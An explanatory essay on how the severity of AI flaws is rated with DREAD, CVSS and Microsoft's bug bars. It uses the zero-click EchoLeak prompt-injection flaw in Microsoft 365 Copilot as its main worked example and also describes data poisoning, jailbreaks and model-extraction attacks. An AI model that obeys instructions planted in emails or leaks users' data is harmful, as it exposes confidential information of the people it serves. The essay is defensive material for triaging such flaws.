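# Numeric scores and categorical scales for rating the severity of AI failures and vulnerabilities

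## What does a severity rating measure, and what is it used for?

A severity rating records how bad the consequences of a flaw or failure are, or could be. In computer security, people usually rate vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit to cause harm. With AI systems, they may also rate incidents, which are events in which the system caused harm or nearly did, whether or not anyone attacked it. Some raters give a number, commonly between 0 and 10, while others pick a named level, such as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. Many of the people who now rate AI failures borrowed these methods from ordinary software security.

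A severity rating can measure the harm a flaw could cause, even if no one has been harmed. One example is CVE-2025-32711, as it is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider who sent a user an email could expose data within the assistant's reach, even if the user didn't click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) lists internal emails, spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk, some of it potentially confidential. The start-up Aim Security found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft took about five months to fix it, then said that the flaw had affected no customers and that they didn't need to do anything.

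### What people do with a rating

The most obvious use of a severity rating is to decide what to fix first. Microsoft tells its customers that, among flaws in its online services, it always prioritizes those rated Important or Critical. People need to sort by rating because there are too many flaws to weigh one by one. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 and still could not clear their backlog. These figures cover all kinds of software, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

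Severity ratings also help determine how much companies pay for vulnerability reports. A bug bounty is a reward that a company offers outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Under Microsoft's late 2024 terms for its consumer Copilot products, a Critical flaw earned between $12,000 and $30,000, an Important one earned between $4,000 and $12,000, and a Moderate or Low one earned nothing. The quality of the written report determined the amount within each range, so a poor report of a Critical flaw earned the same $12,000 as an excellent report of an Important one. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) tied the programme to two of the company's published severity tables, one for AI systems and one for online services. The finder has a reason to argue for a higher rating, and the company that assigns the rating also pays the reward.

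Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay (quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems. According to Latham & Watkins's *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, these are 15 days in general, ten if the incident may have caused a death, and two for a widespread infringement. This is a crude severity scale, in which the provider first decides whether the incident is serious and the kind of harm then determines the deadline.

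A rating can also delay a release. If a team has agreed not to ship a product with an open Critical flaw, whoever assigns the label can stop the launch, and the people who wanted to ship will probably object.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

Severity is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Risk combines the two, and *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it this way. Priority is the order in which someone should act on problems, which depends on risk and on other factors, such as whether a fix exists and who can apply it.

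The Copilot flaw shows how much severity, risk and priority can differ. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as Critical. For likelihood, the entry gives a figure from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. That figure was about 7% as of 16 November 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation in June 2025. The risk was therefore a grave harm with a modest chance of occurring, and even 7% looks high for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier. The priority for customers was nil, because Microsoft had already updated the product and they had nothing to install. The severity score was still 9.3, so a customer who sorted a to-do list by severity alone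 would have put this flaw at the top even though it required no action.

The base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures severity, not risk, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains the system. Companies often ignore this distinction. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier critique by Spring and colleagues that firms use the base score directly as a risk rating. The way NIST publishes scores may contribute to this, because busy readers will use the base score that its National Vulnerability Database supplies. To account for how the threat has changed over time or what the flaw would mean in a particular organisation, they have to use the database's calculator themselves.

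Severity and likelihood are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, because many severity schemes also count how easy the attack is. In Microsoft's severity table for AI systems, a flaw that lets an attacker extract another user's data through manipulated input is Critical if the victim doesn't have to click on anything, and Important if the victim does. At the 2024 bounty rates, the gap between those two labels was worth $18,000 on a high-quality report. The stolen data could be identical in both cases, but the attack succeeds more readily when no click is needed, and that is surely part of how likely the harm is. Four of the eight base metrics in CVSS version 3.1 likewise describe the conditions for the attack rather than its result. Including ease of attack is defensible if the aim is to decide what to fix, but anyone who then multiplies the rating by a likelihood counts that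 ease twice.

### Numeric or categorical: two questions in one

The rater's choices and the final rating can each be numeric or categorical, and a scheme can use one type for the choices and the other for the rating. In DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, the rater gives each of five factors a number and then averages them. In CVSS, the rater chooses among written levels, such as None, Low and High, and a formula turns the choices into a score. A bug bar is a table that lists types of flaw and their consequences, with a label beside each description. The rater finds the description that fits and uses its label. The AI severity table is one example, and Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* is a general one for ordinary software.

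| Scheme | What the rater chooses | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | A number for each factor | A number |
| CVSS | A described level for each metric | A number from 0.0 to 10.0 |
| Bug bar | The description that fits the flaw | A label |

A formula produced the Copilot flaw's score of 9.3 from a set of separate judgments, including that the impact on confidentiality was High and that the attack needed no action from the user. Nobody at Microsoft had to choose between 9.2 and 9.3. People commonly convert the score into a word using severity bands, which are ranges of scores that share a label. Wunder and colleagues give the bands as Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). A flaw scored 8.9 therefore has the same label as one scored 7.0, but a different label from one scored 9.0. The bands are conventions and can change. Under version 2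 of CVSS, NVD called everything from 7.0 to 10.0 High and had no Critical band.

### What comparisons a scale allows

Whether arithmetic on a numeric rating is meaningful depends on the kind of scale it uses. People usually sort scales into the four types that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946, when he was thinking about how to measure sensation. The everyday examples below come mostly from his table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

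- A nominal scale only tells things apart, as numbers on players' shirts do. Microsoft's AI table treats harmful content this way: it names categories such as hate speech and self-harm and gives them no severity.
- An ordinal scale adds order. One mineral is harder than another, and Critical is worse than Important, but nobody knows by how much.
- An interval scale has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.
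- A ratio scale has a true zero, so that ratios make sense too. A leak that exposes 2,000 people's records exposes twice as many as a leak of 1,000.

Stevens distinguished the types by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they convey. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) set this out formally in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. If *s* is the number given to a case and *f* is a renumbering, then *f* is permissible on an ordinal scale if it keeps the order: *s*(*i*) > *s*(*j*) exactly when *f*(*s*(*i*)) > *f*(*s*(*j*)). On an interval scale, one may only multiply by a positive constant and add any constant. On a ratio scale, one may only multiply by a positive constant. According to Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if permissible renumbering doesn't change the statistic's meaning.

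To see why this matters for severity, suppose that product A has one Critical flaw and two Low ones, while product B has one Important flaw and two Moderate ones. Number the levels from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical. A averages 2.0 and B about 2.3, so B looks worse. Now let Critical count as 10 and leave the other levels alone. The order of the levels has not changed, but A averages 4.0 and B is still at 2.3, so A looks worse. The written ratings are the same throughout, and the verdict came from a numbering that somebody picked. The median does not have this trouble: it is Low for A and Moderate for B either way. (Whether the median is what one wants, given that it ignores A's Critical flaw entirely, is another matter.)

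Statisticians have mostly refused to accept Stevens's rules as a ban. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story by Frederic Lord in which a professor is accused of selling freshmen unusually low football numbers. The rules forbid averaging shirt numbers because they are nominal, but averaging them is a sensible way to test the accusation. John Tukey objected that all knowledge rests on approximation, and even Stevens granted that forbidden statistics often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves argue that choosing methods by scale type does not work in practice.

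They are right about the ban, but this shows only that an average of ratings can help answer a particular question, if somebody checks that it does. It does not show that a 9 is three times as bad as a 3. Spring and colleagues objected that the CVSS formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". Unless somebody justifies it, the cautious approach is to treat CVSS scores as ordinal, even though their decimal places make them look like an interval scale. A flaw scored 9.3 then ranks above one scored 7.5, but we don't know how much more severe it is. Order may be enough to decide which of two flaws to fix first, but adding up scores to compare two products also requires knowing the size of the differences between them.

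### Reliability, validity and comparability

Even a simple ranking by severity depends on the quality of the ratings. Ratings are reliable if different people, or the same person on different days, give the same case the same rating. They are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, so that flaws with higher ratings are more serious. They are comparable if the same rating means the same severity in different cases, products or organisations.

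Ratings can be reliable without being useful or comparable. A team that marks every flaw Critical is perfectly reliable, but its ratings are useless. Two companies can each apply their own bug bar consistently, and one company's Important may still be the other's Moderate. Unreliability, however, undermines both usefulness and comparability. If two raters cannot agree about one flaw, there is little point in comparing the first rater's score for it with the second rater's score for another. The designers of CVSS wanted scores to be comparable whoever did the scoring, as Wunder and colleagues note, and that requires reliable raters.

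Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 9.3 (Critical) and NIST scored it 7.5 (High) using the same version of CVSS, according to GCVE. A single pair of scores is not enough to judge how reliable CVSS is, for AI flaws or for any others. Which score is closer to the truth is a question of validity, and there are no actual losses to check either one against, since Microsoft reports that no customer was harmed. Such pairs will also become rarer. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has no longer routinely added its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already supplied one. NIST wants to avoid duplicating effort, which is reasonable given its backlog, but the duplicate scores also made it easy to notice when two raters disagreed.

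## How do DREAD and CVSS turn judgements into numbers?

DREAD and CVSS both combine several judgements into one number, but only in DREAD do raters give their judgements as numbers. Security engineers built both for ordinary software, and nearly everything known about how they work in practice comes from that use. The one AI case here, the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711, is a worked example for both.

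### DREAD: five scores and an average

DREAD began at Microsoft in the early 2000s. A textbook chapter, University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team with starting it. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc then published it in their book *Writing Secure Code*. The name is an acronym of five factors:

- Damage potential: how much harm a successful attack would do.
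- Reproducibility: how reliably the attack works when someone repeats it.
- Exploitability: how little skill and effort the attack takes.
- Affected users: how many people the attack would hurt.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find the flaw.

The rater scores each factor from 1 to 10, and the DREAD rating is the average of the five scores. Some versions start at 0, and some add the scores instead, which gives larger numbers but the same ranking. Only damage and affected users describe consequences. The other three factors describe how easily an attack could happen, so three-fifths of the rating is closer to likelihood than to severity in the strict sense.

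Suppose two engineers score the Copilot flaw and agree on all the facts.

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 9: confidential emails and files could leak | 7: the attacker can read data but can't destroy it |
| Reproducibility | 8: the attack needs nothing from the victim | 6: a language model may not respond the same way twice |
| Exploitability | 9: one email is enough | 6: wording an email so that the assistant obeys it takes skill |
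| Affected users | 9: every customer with the assistant is at risk | 5: each email reaches only one user's data |
| Discoverability | 10: assume that somebody will find it | 3: it took a specialist firm to find it |
| Average | 9.0 | 5.4 |

These scores are invented, but I doubt a manager could call any of them wrong. Rater A's 10 for discoverability even follows Howard and LeBlanc's advice. According to Cogley, in *Keep the numbers meaningful in Security Reviews*, they recommended always giving that factor a 10 because someone will eventually find every flaw. Following that advice makes the factor useless for ranking, since it adds the same two points to every average.

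### Why Microsoft switched to bug bars

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, has been arguing against DREAD for well over a decade. His main complaint in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is that raters have no agreed way to tell a 6 from a 7 for damage or exploitability. He expects ratings to be least consistent in the middle of the scale. He also thinks people tend to underestimate how discoverable their own product's bugs are.

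Jonathan Cogley, the founder of a software consultancy, had the same trouble when his team reviewed a client's system. They couldn't say what separated a 7 from an 8, and they struggled to stay consistent across 50 or more threats. They replaced the ten-point scores with low (1), medium (2) and high (3), and cut the five factors to two, severity and likelihood. Shostack, though, dislikes people saying that DREAD "can also be a 1-3 system", because the same name then covers several incompatible methods. He would rather someone published a revision with its own version number.

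The vague difference between a 6 and a 7 matters mainly because teams set cut-offs. Shostack gives the example of a rule that everything above 6.5 gets fixed. Under that rule, a team would fix the Copilot flaw if it used Rater A's score but not if it used Rater B's. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because nobody has shown that flaws become worth fixing at 6.5 rather than at 6 or 7.

Discoverability makes this worse because it can change overnight. A flaw might deserve a 1 on Monday and a 10 on Tuesday, after someone posts it to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where researchers publish vulnerabilities. In the Copilot example, if publication raised Rater B's discoverability score from 3 to 10, the average would rise from 5.4 to 6.8 and cross the cut-off, even though the code, the data at risk and the number of customers hadn't changed. Shostack wants a rating that someone can assign once and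 then mostly leave alone, which DREAD can't provide while it includes discoverability.

This also explains why DREAD worked badly for bugs that outsiders reported. There is little point in asking how easily someone could find a bug that an outsider has already found. A company therefore needs another way to rate outside reports, and the two ratings can conflict. A flaw that the company's own engineers had rated 5.5 and left unfixed might need a critical update if an outsider reported it. Shostack writes that Microsoft repeatedly ran into such conflicts and switched to bug bars as a result.

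Shostack's account, although it is one man's recollection, makes more sense than the Wisconsin chapter's claim that STRIDE replaced DREAD inside Microsoft. STRIDE is a list of threat types and doesn't rate anything, so it could hardly have replaced DREAD. The chapter itself describes the two as complementary.

Shostack has two further objections. The affected-users factor makes a flaw in a niche product look minor, even if it lets an attacker run any code on the user's machine. He asks whether such a flaw matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word, and says he hopes the Flight Simulator team would fix theirs anyway. DREAD also ignores what a fix would require, whether in work or in lost features. Microsoft might give Office macros, the small programs that users embed in documents, a 10 and still keep them because they are a key feature. But wrong permissions on a cloud storage folder take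 so little work to correct that their score hardly matters. CVSS ignores what a fix would require too, as Shostack partly concedes when he says that other systems share the problem. He thinks a sharp cut-off makes the problem worse.

### Can DREAD be consistent?

Some practitioners have found DREAD usable. Adrian Sanabria, whose firm's penetration testers (people companies pay to break into their systems) used it, defended its scoring as clear and consistent in a January 2019 thread on the security mailing list Dailydave, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. Shostack replied that anyone who got consistent scores must be using something more than DREAD as its inventors described it, perhaps a set of examples showing what counts as a 7 or a 3.

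Sanabria then softened his position somewhat, saying he found nothing "fatally wrong" with DREAD. He acknowledged that his standards might be low, because he had never known penetration testing to be consistent between consultants. In his own work, the results depended mostly on whether he could break in and how likely a malicious attacker was to do the same. High, medium and low ratings seemed pointless to him from an attacker's perspective. His colleagues had discussed replacing DREAD but had found few alternatives.

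Shostack answered with an example of how people can bargain over the scores. If a team treats 8 and above as critical and a flaw scores exactly 8.0, someone who would rather not deal with it might notice the 7 for discoverability and ask whether it could be a 6. Lowering that one factor by a point reduces the average by 0.2, enough to put the flaw below the threshold. Shostack says it is hard to refuse without guidance on what separates a 6 from a 7.

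Neither man offered data, but their positions are compatible if Sanabria's colleagues had worked out shared examples, or anchors, for the scores. The consistency would then have come from those anchors rather than from the five numbers. Anchors help only if they fit the case, and the ones in the Wisconsin chapter fit the Copilot flaw badly. The chapter's damage scale gives 5 for information disclosure and 8 for compromised non-sensitive user data, and the flaw arguably matches both. Its exploitability scale gives 10 to an attack that needs only a web browser and 9 to one that needs a web proxy, a tool for intercepting web traffic, but it has no entry for an attack by email. These anchors were written for websites, and an AI assistant needs different ones.

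### CVSS 3.1: eight choices and a formula

In CVSS, the rater chooses a level for each metric, and the system sets the number. A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST took it over in 2005. Version 3.1, which both Microsoft and NIST used for the Copilot flaw, appeared in 2019. It has eight base metrics, and every level has a fixed value. The values below come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

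| Metric | What the rater decides | Levels and values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attack takes preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 for Low and 0.5 for High if Scope is Changed) |
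| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm can spread beyond the security authority of the flawed component | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secrecy the attack destroys | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can tamper with data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
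| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can cut off access | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

There are 2,592 possible combinations. People write a combination as a vector, a short string that lists the level chosen for each metric. The formula, as NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets it out, has three steps:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
- Impact starts from the combined loss, *L* = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). If Scope is Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × *L*. If Scope is Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵.
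- The base score is Impact + Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if Scope is Changed. The formula caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

Exploitability is a product, so a single difficult condition lowers the whole value. In the combined loss, each further kind of harm adds less than the one before. One High impact gives 0.56, two give about 0.81, and three give about 0.91.

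Microsoft and NIST both scored the Copilot flaw as an attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges required and no user interaction, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. They also both rated the impact on confidentiality as High and on availability as None. According to GCVE, they differed on only two of the eight metrics, and the rest of the calculation depends on those two.

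| Step | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Combined loss, *L* | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Impact + Exploitability | 8.60 | 7.48 |
| After the 1.08 multiplier | 9.29 | does not apply |
| Base score, rounded up | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

The term raised to the 15th power lowers Microsoft's score by less than 0.004. For flaws with Changed scope and three High impacts, it lowers the impact sub-score by about 0.6.

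Running the formula on the combinations in between shows what each choice is worth.

| Scope | Integrity | No click | One click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None (NIST's choice) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Changed | Low (Microsoft's choice) | 9.3 | 8.2 |

Changing Scope alone adds 1.1 points to NIST's score, and a Low integrity impact alone adds 0.7. Neither is enough to make the flaw Critical, so Microsoft's Critical label depends on both.

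Microsoft and NIST gave no reasons in the record, but there are plausible ones. Copilot reads a user's mailbox, files and chats. For Scope, the attack stays inside one system if these all count as a single Microsoft system, but it crosses a boundary if the mailbox counts as a separate system with its own access rules. For integrity, the attacker's instructions change what the assistant does, which might count as tampering even if no files change. The definitions don't obviously settle either question. Wunder and colleagues found that professional users also rated Scope inconsistently for common flaws in ordinary software.

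The last column shows what the scores would be if the victim had to click on something. This requirement lowers Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5, each a drop of one severity band. The impact part of the score, which covers the theft itself, stays the same.

Microsoft's vector also contains three optional entries, which record that no one had demonstrated working exploit code, that an official fix existed and that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. CVSS 3.1 uses these for a separate temporal score, so they do not affect the 9.3.

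### Where the numbers in the formula came from

The definition of an adjacent network doesn't imply the value 0.62. Mell and colleagues report that Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made this a central objection to CVSS. The levels are ordinal, and giving them values adds distances and ratios that a ranking doesn't contain. Spring and colleagues compared arithmetic on such values to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The values also put unrelated things on one scale. In the table above, 0.62 stands for an attacker on an adjacent network, an attacker who needs an ordinary account (if Scope is Unchanged) and a victim who has to click. The CVSS specification doesn't explain why these three should count equally, or why the formula combines the values as it does.

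Art Manion, one of Spring's co-authors, went further and called for CVSS scoring to be replaced, as TechTarget reported in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. Dave Aitel, who shared the critique on the Dailydave mailing list, described CVSS as a buggy compression algorithm that squeezes complicated qualitative data onto a number line. He accepted losing information as long as the scores preserved what mattered, but he read the critics as saying there was no reason to believe they did.

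The formula looks odd because it was fitted to expert judgements. According to Mell and colleagues, in 2014 and 2015 the special interest group that maintains CVSS described a set of real vulnerabilities as vectors, and its members used their own judgement to label each one Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. They gave hired mathematicians these labels and a target range of scores for each severity band, and asked for an equation that would put every vector in its range. The mathematicians came close but didn't fully succeed, so the specification allows an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5, meaning that a score may fall up to half a point outside the range the experts intended.

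The categorical judgements came first, and the formula is a curve fitted to them. This helps explain the 15th power, but the group never published the data behind the fit, so outsiders couldn't check it.

Mell and colleagues tried to supply the missing test. Twelve members of the special interest group, including Spring, compared 66 vectors in pairs. They judged whether one was less severe than the other, equally severe or more severe, and whether any difference was small or large. They were told to rely on their own opinions rather than existing scores. The 66 vectors accounted for 90% of the ordinary software vulnerabilities that NVD had scored with version 3.1 by January 2021. Mell and colleagues used a voting procedure to merge the twelve rankings into one, then looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that would fit the merged ranking. CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points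 on average and by 0.40 at most. All but one of the vectors were in the same severity band in both sets. The exception had a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium), but the ranking implied 7.2 (High).

This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the opinion of the people who maintain it. The fit looks somewhat better than it might otherwise because the method chose the most favourable scores that the ranking allowed, and because all twelve experts belonged to the group behind CVSS and co-authored the test. The test left out more than 2,400 other vectors with non-zero scores. It also didn't measure whether vectors with higher scores lead to greater losses, so it couldn't reveal a mistake that all the maintainers shared.

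Mell and colleagues concede most of the objection. They agree that arithmetic on ordinal levels is invalid in most cases, that the group created the formula in private, and that people cannot understand it by reading it. They argue that none of this matters if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities, because one can then treat the formula as a black box and check whether the ranking is right. This is persuasive, but it means accepting that the scores are only ordinal.

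### CVSS 4.0: ranking instead of a formula

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, as Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023) records. It replaced the fitted equation with a ranking that experts made by comparing vectors. FIRST describes how it built the new scores:

1. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million vectors once one includes the metrics for threats and for the user's own environment. No one could rank that many, so the special interest group sorted them into 270 sets of roughly similar severity.
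2. Experts compared the sets in pairs and said which was more severe.
3. An algorithm turned the comparisons into a single order. This was Elo, the method that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Each set gained points when experts judged it more severe than another, and the gap in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher one worse.
4. The group decided where the bands should begin. Five of its more than 30 members each marked the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical in the order, and the group used the average of their choices.
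5. A clustering method fitted the sets into the scores available in each band. Critical has only 11, from 9.0 to 10.0, while Low has 39. Sets with the closest Elo points share a score.
6. The group added small adjustments within each set, so that changing any metric changes the score by at least 0.1.

The metrics changed as well. Instead of Scope, the rater now records the impact on the vulnerable system and, separately, the impact on any other system the attack reaches. User Interaction now has three levels, which distinguish a victim who does something ordinary and involuntary from one who has to take a specific, conscious step. For the Copilot flaw, a rater using the new metrics would have to state whether the harm fell on the assistant or on the mailbox behind it. The metrics would not define where one system ends and the other begins, so Microsoft and NIST could still have disagreed.

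This deals with much of Spring and colleagues' complaint about the formula. Nobody has to explain why an adjacent network is worth 0.62, because the main ranking no longer depends on such values. FIRST has also published the steps. Unlike anything in version 3.1, the Elo points have a meaning that anyone can state: they predict how experts will compare two kinds of flaw.

Converting the points to scores loses some of their meaning, however. The group scaled each severity band separately, in effect joining four scoring systems end to end. A step of 0.1 within Critical therefore need not match a step of 0.1 within Low, and the difference between 8.9 and 9.0 depends on where five volunteers drew a line. The final adjustments follow a rule about the order of levels within each metric, not new expert comparisons, although FIRST intended them to stay smaller than the uncertainty in the ranking.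 Version 4.0 thus gives people a better reason to trust the order of the scores but little reason to do arithmetic with them, and the scores still measure expert opinion rather than damage.

CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group to which Spring belonged, has an implementation of CVSS version 4.0 that feeds the grouped metrics into a decision table and returns only a severity label, with no numerical score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* documents this implementation, which evidently keeps most of the version 4.0 method.

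### What numeric schemes do well

Part of the case for CVSS is that it improved on earlier scoring. Nathaniel Ferguson, another contributor to the Dailydave thread, had worked at several security consultancies that used no common standard. He recalled reports in which the numbers "were basically just made up" and followed no sound statistical method. He wrote that CVSS at least gave everyone the same scale, rather than whatever a salesman or an operations manager had invented. Another reply in the thread blamed poor vulnerability management, not CVSS, for the misuse of base scores as risk ratings.

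A shared formula helps when factors conflict. One flaw might expose everything but require a password and a click, while another exposes a little to anyone on the internet. Someone weighing these factors in their head may decide differently at different times, but the CVSS formula applies the same weights every time. Those weights may be wrong, but they are the same for everyone, and a critic can point to the one that seems mistaken.

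Teams can also use scores to sort long lists, but many vulnerabilities share the same CVSS score even though scores go to one decimal place. Of the 73,446 vulnerabilities in the NVD data that Mell and colleagues used, 9,979 had the same vector, which the formula scores at 9.8. Almost one in seven was tied near the top of the scale, and a team would have needed other information to choose among them. The data covered software of every kind, so a list of AI flaws might have more ties or fewer.

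The vector is the CVSS feature most worth copying, for AI flaws as for any others. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the vector along with the score. DREAD's five numbers would show that Rater A and Rater B disagreed about affected users, but not that one was counting customers and the other was counting victims per email. Each letter in a CVSS vector refers to a written definition, though the vector doesn't give the rater's reasons either. Microsoft and NIST scored the Copilot flaw 1.8 points apart, and their vectors show that the whole gap comes from Scope and Integrity, which a customer couldn't tell from the scores alone. The customer can then decide which answers are right for their own systems and recalculate the score.

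## How does a bug bar assign a severity?

A bug bar sets the severity of each kind of flaw in advance, so the rater does not calculate a score. Microsoft adopted this method after DREAD produced conflicting ratings for the same bugs, and it now publishes bug bars for Windows, online services and AI systems.

### Finding the row

The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the type of flaw, such as information disclosure (an attacker can read something private) or denial of service (an attacker can stop the system from working).
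2. Find the row that describes what an attacker could do with this particular flaw.
3. Read off the level.
4. Apply whatever duty the organisation attaches to that level, such as a deadline for the fix or a ban on release.

Microsoft's sample bar for ordinary software has one table for servers and another for programs on a user's own computer. On a server, a flaw is Critical if an anonymous attacker can use it to run code from a distance, and Important if the attacker needs an ordinary account first. A leak of random scraps of memory is Low. For denial of service on servers, the bar has a grid that covers every combination of three facts:

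| What happens to the server | Anonymous attacker, common set-up | Anonymous attacker, unusual set-up | Logged-in attacker, common set-up | Logged-in attacker, unusual set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a restart or reinstallation | Important | Important | Moderate | Moderate |
| A small attack disables it, and it takes a while to recover | Important | Important | Moderate | Low |
| It recovers shortly after the attack stops | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |

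Suppose an attacker can crash a web server by sending it a few packets of data, without logging in, and an administrator then has to restart it. Microsoft's bug bar rates this flaw Important, or Moderate if the attacker has to log in first. It never rates an outage Critical, however much the outage costs, because Microsoft reserves that level for flaws that give an attacker control of the machine.

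Even here the rater needs some judgement. An outage counts as temporary if the server recovers "shortly", and Microsoft lets each product team decide how long that is. The grid also omits an exception that appears elsewhere in the same document. If a logged-in user can bring down a high-value server, such as the one that checks everybody's passwords, the flaw is Important rather than Moderate.

The bar contains no deadlines, so the fourth step depends on a separate rule. For online services, Microsoft prioritizes Important and Critical flaws, so the line between Moderate and Important is the one most worth arguing about. Under Microsoft's current Windows bar, engineers can't rate elevation of privilege (an attacker gaining powers they shouldn't have) below Important merely because the victim has to do something first.

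### From a list of threats to an AI bug bar

Microsoft's bar for AI systems began as a supplement to its general bar, in which Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) listed nine kinds of deliberate attack on machine-learning systems and left out accidental failures. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, someone could keep submitting a legitimate antivirus program as malware until a detection model learns to block it. The current version of the supplement describes the attacks but doesn't assign them severity levels, so engineers need another source to rate a flaw.

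Microsoft introduced the levels in 2023, when *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced three new groups of flaws: those that manipulate a model's response, those that manipulate the model during training, and those that let an attacker infer hidden information from its answers. Much of the announcement was about what should count as a vulnerability. Inserting an instruction into a prompt counted if it made the model do a completely different task, but inserting irrelevant text didn't. Poisoning counted only if it had a demonstrable effect on the finished model.

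Microsoft also treated a flaw as out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated response. This rule excludes an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to give them a forbidden answer. The severity was higher if the response went to other users or fed into decisions about them.

Unlike the 2023 version, the current bar has no rows for poisoning and doesn't treat extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability. Microsoft still rates prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that the model follows. If these instructions let the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical when the victim doesn't have to click and Important when they do. The same two levels apply to attacks that subtly alter an otherwise valid input, such as an image.

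For attacks that infer information, the level depends on how confidential the information is:

| What the attacker can do | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model's design or weights (its learned numerical values) | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstruct individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Infer a sensitive detail about someone in the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
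| Tell whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Infer sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Extract what other users typed | Important | Low | Low |

Microsoft defines these data classes in its bug bar for online services. Disclosing Highly Confidential data, such as payment details or customer data, would do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Disclosing Confidential data, such as private source code, would do moderate harm. General data is business information that isn't meant for the public.

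These definitions describe business harm, which can be very different from harm to a person. Microsoft lists real-time location data as General, so extracting it from another user's conversation with a model would be rated Low, while extracting source code would be rated Important. Someone hiding from a violent former partner would surely consider the location leak worse. Microsoft may have had anonymous locations in mind, and it allows exceptions case by case, but a rater who simply follows the table will rate this leak too low.

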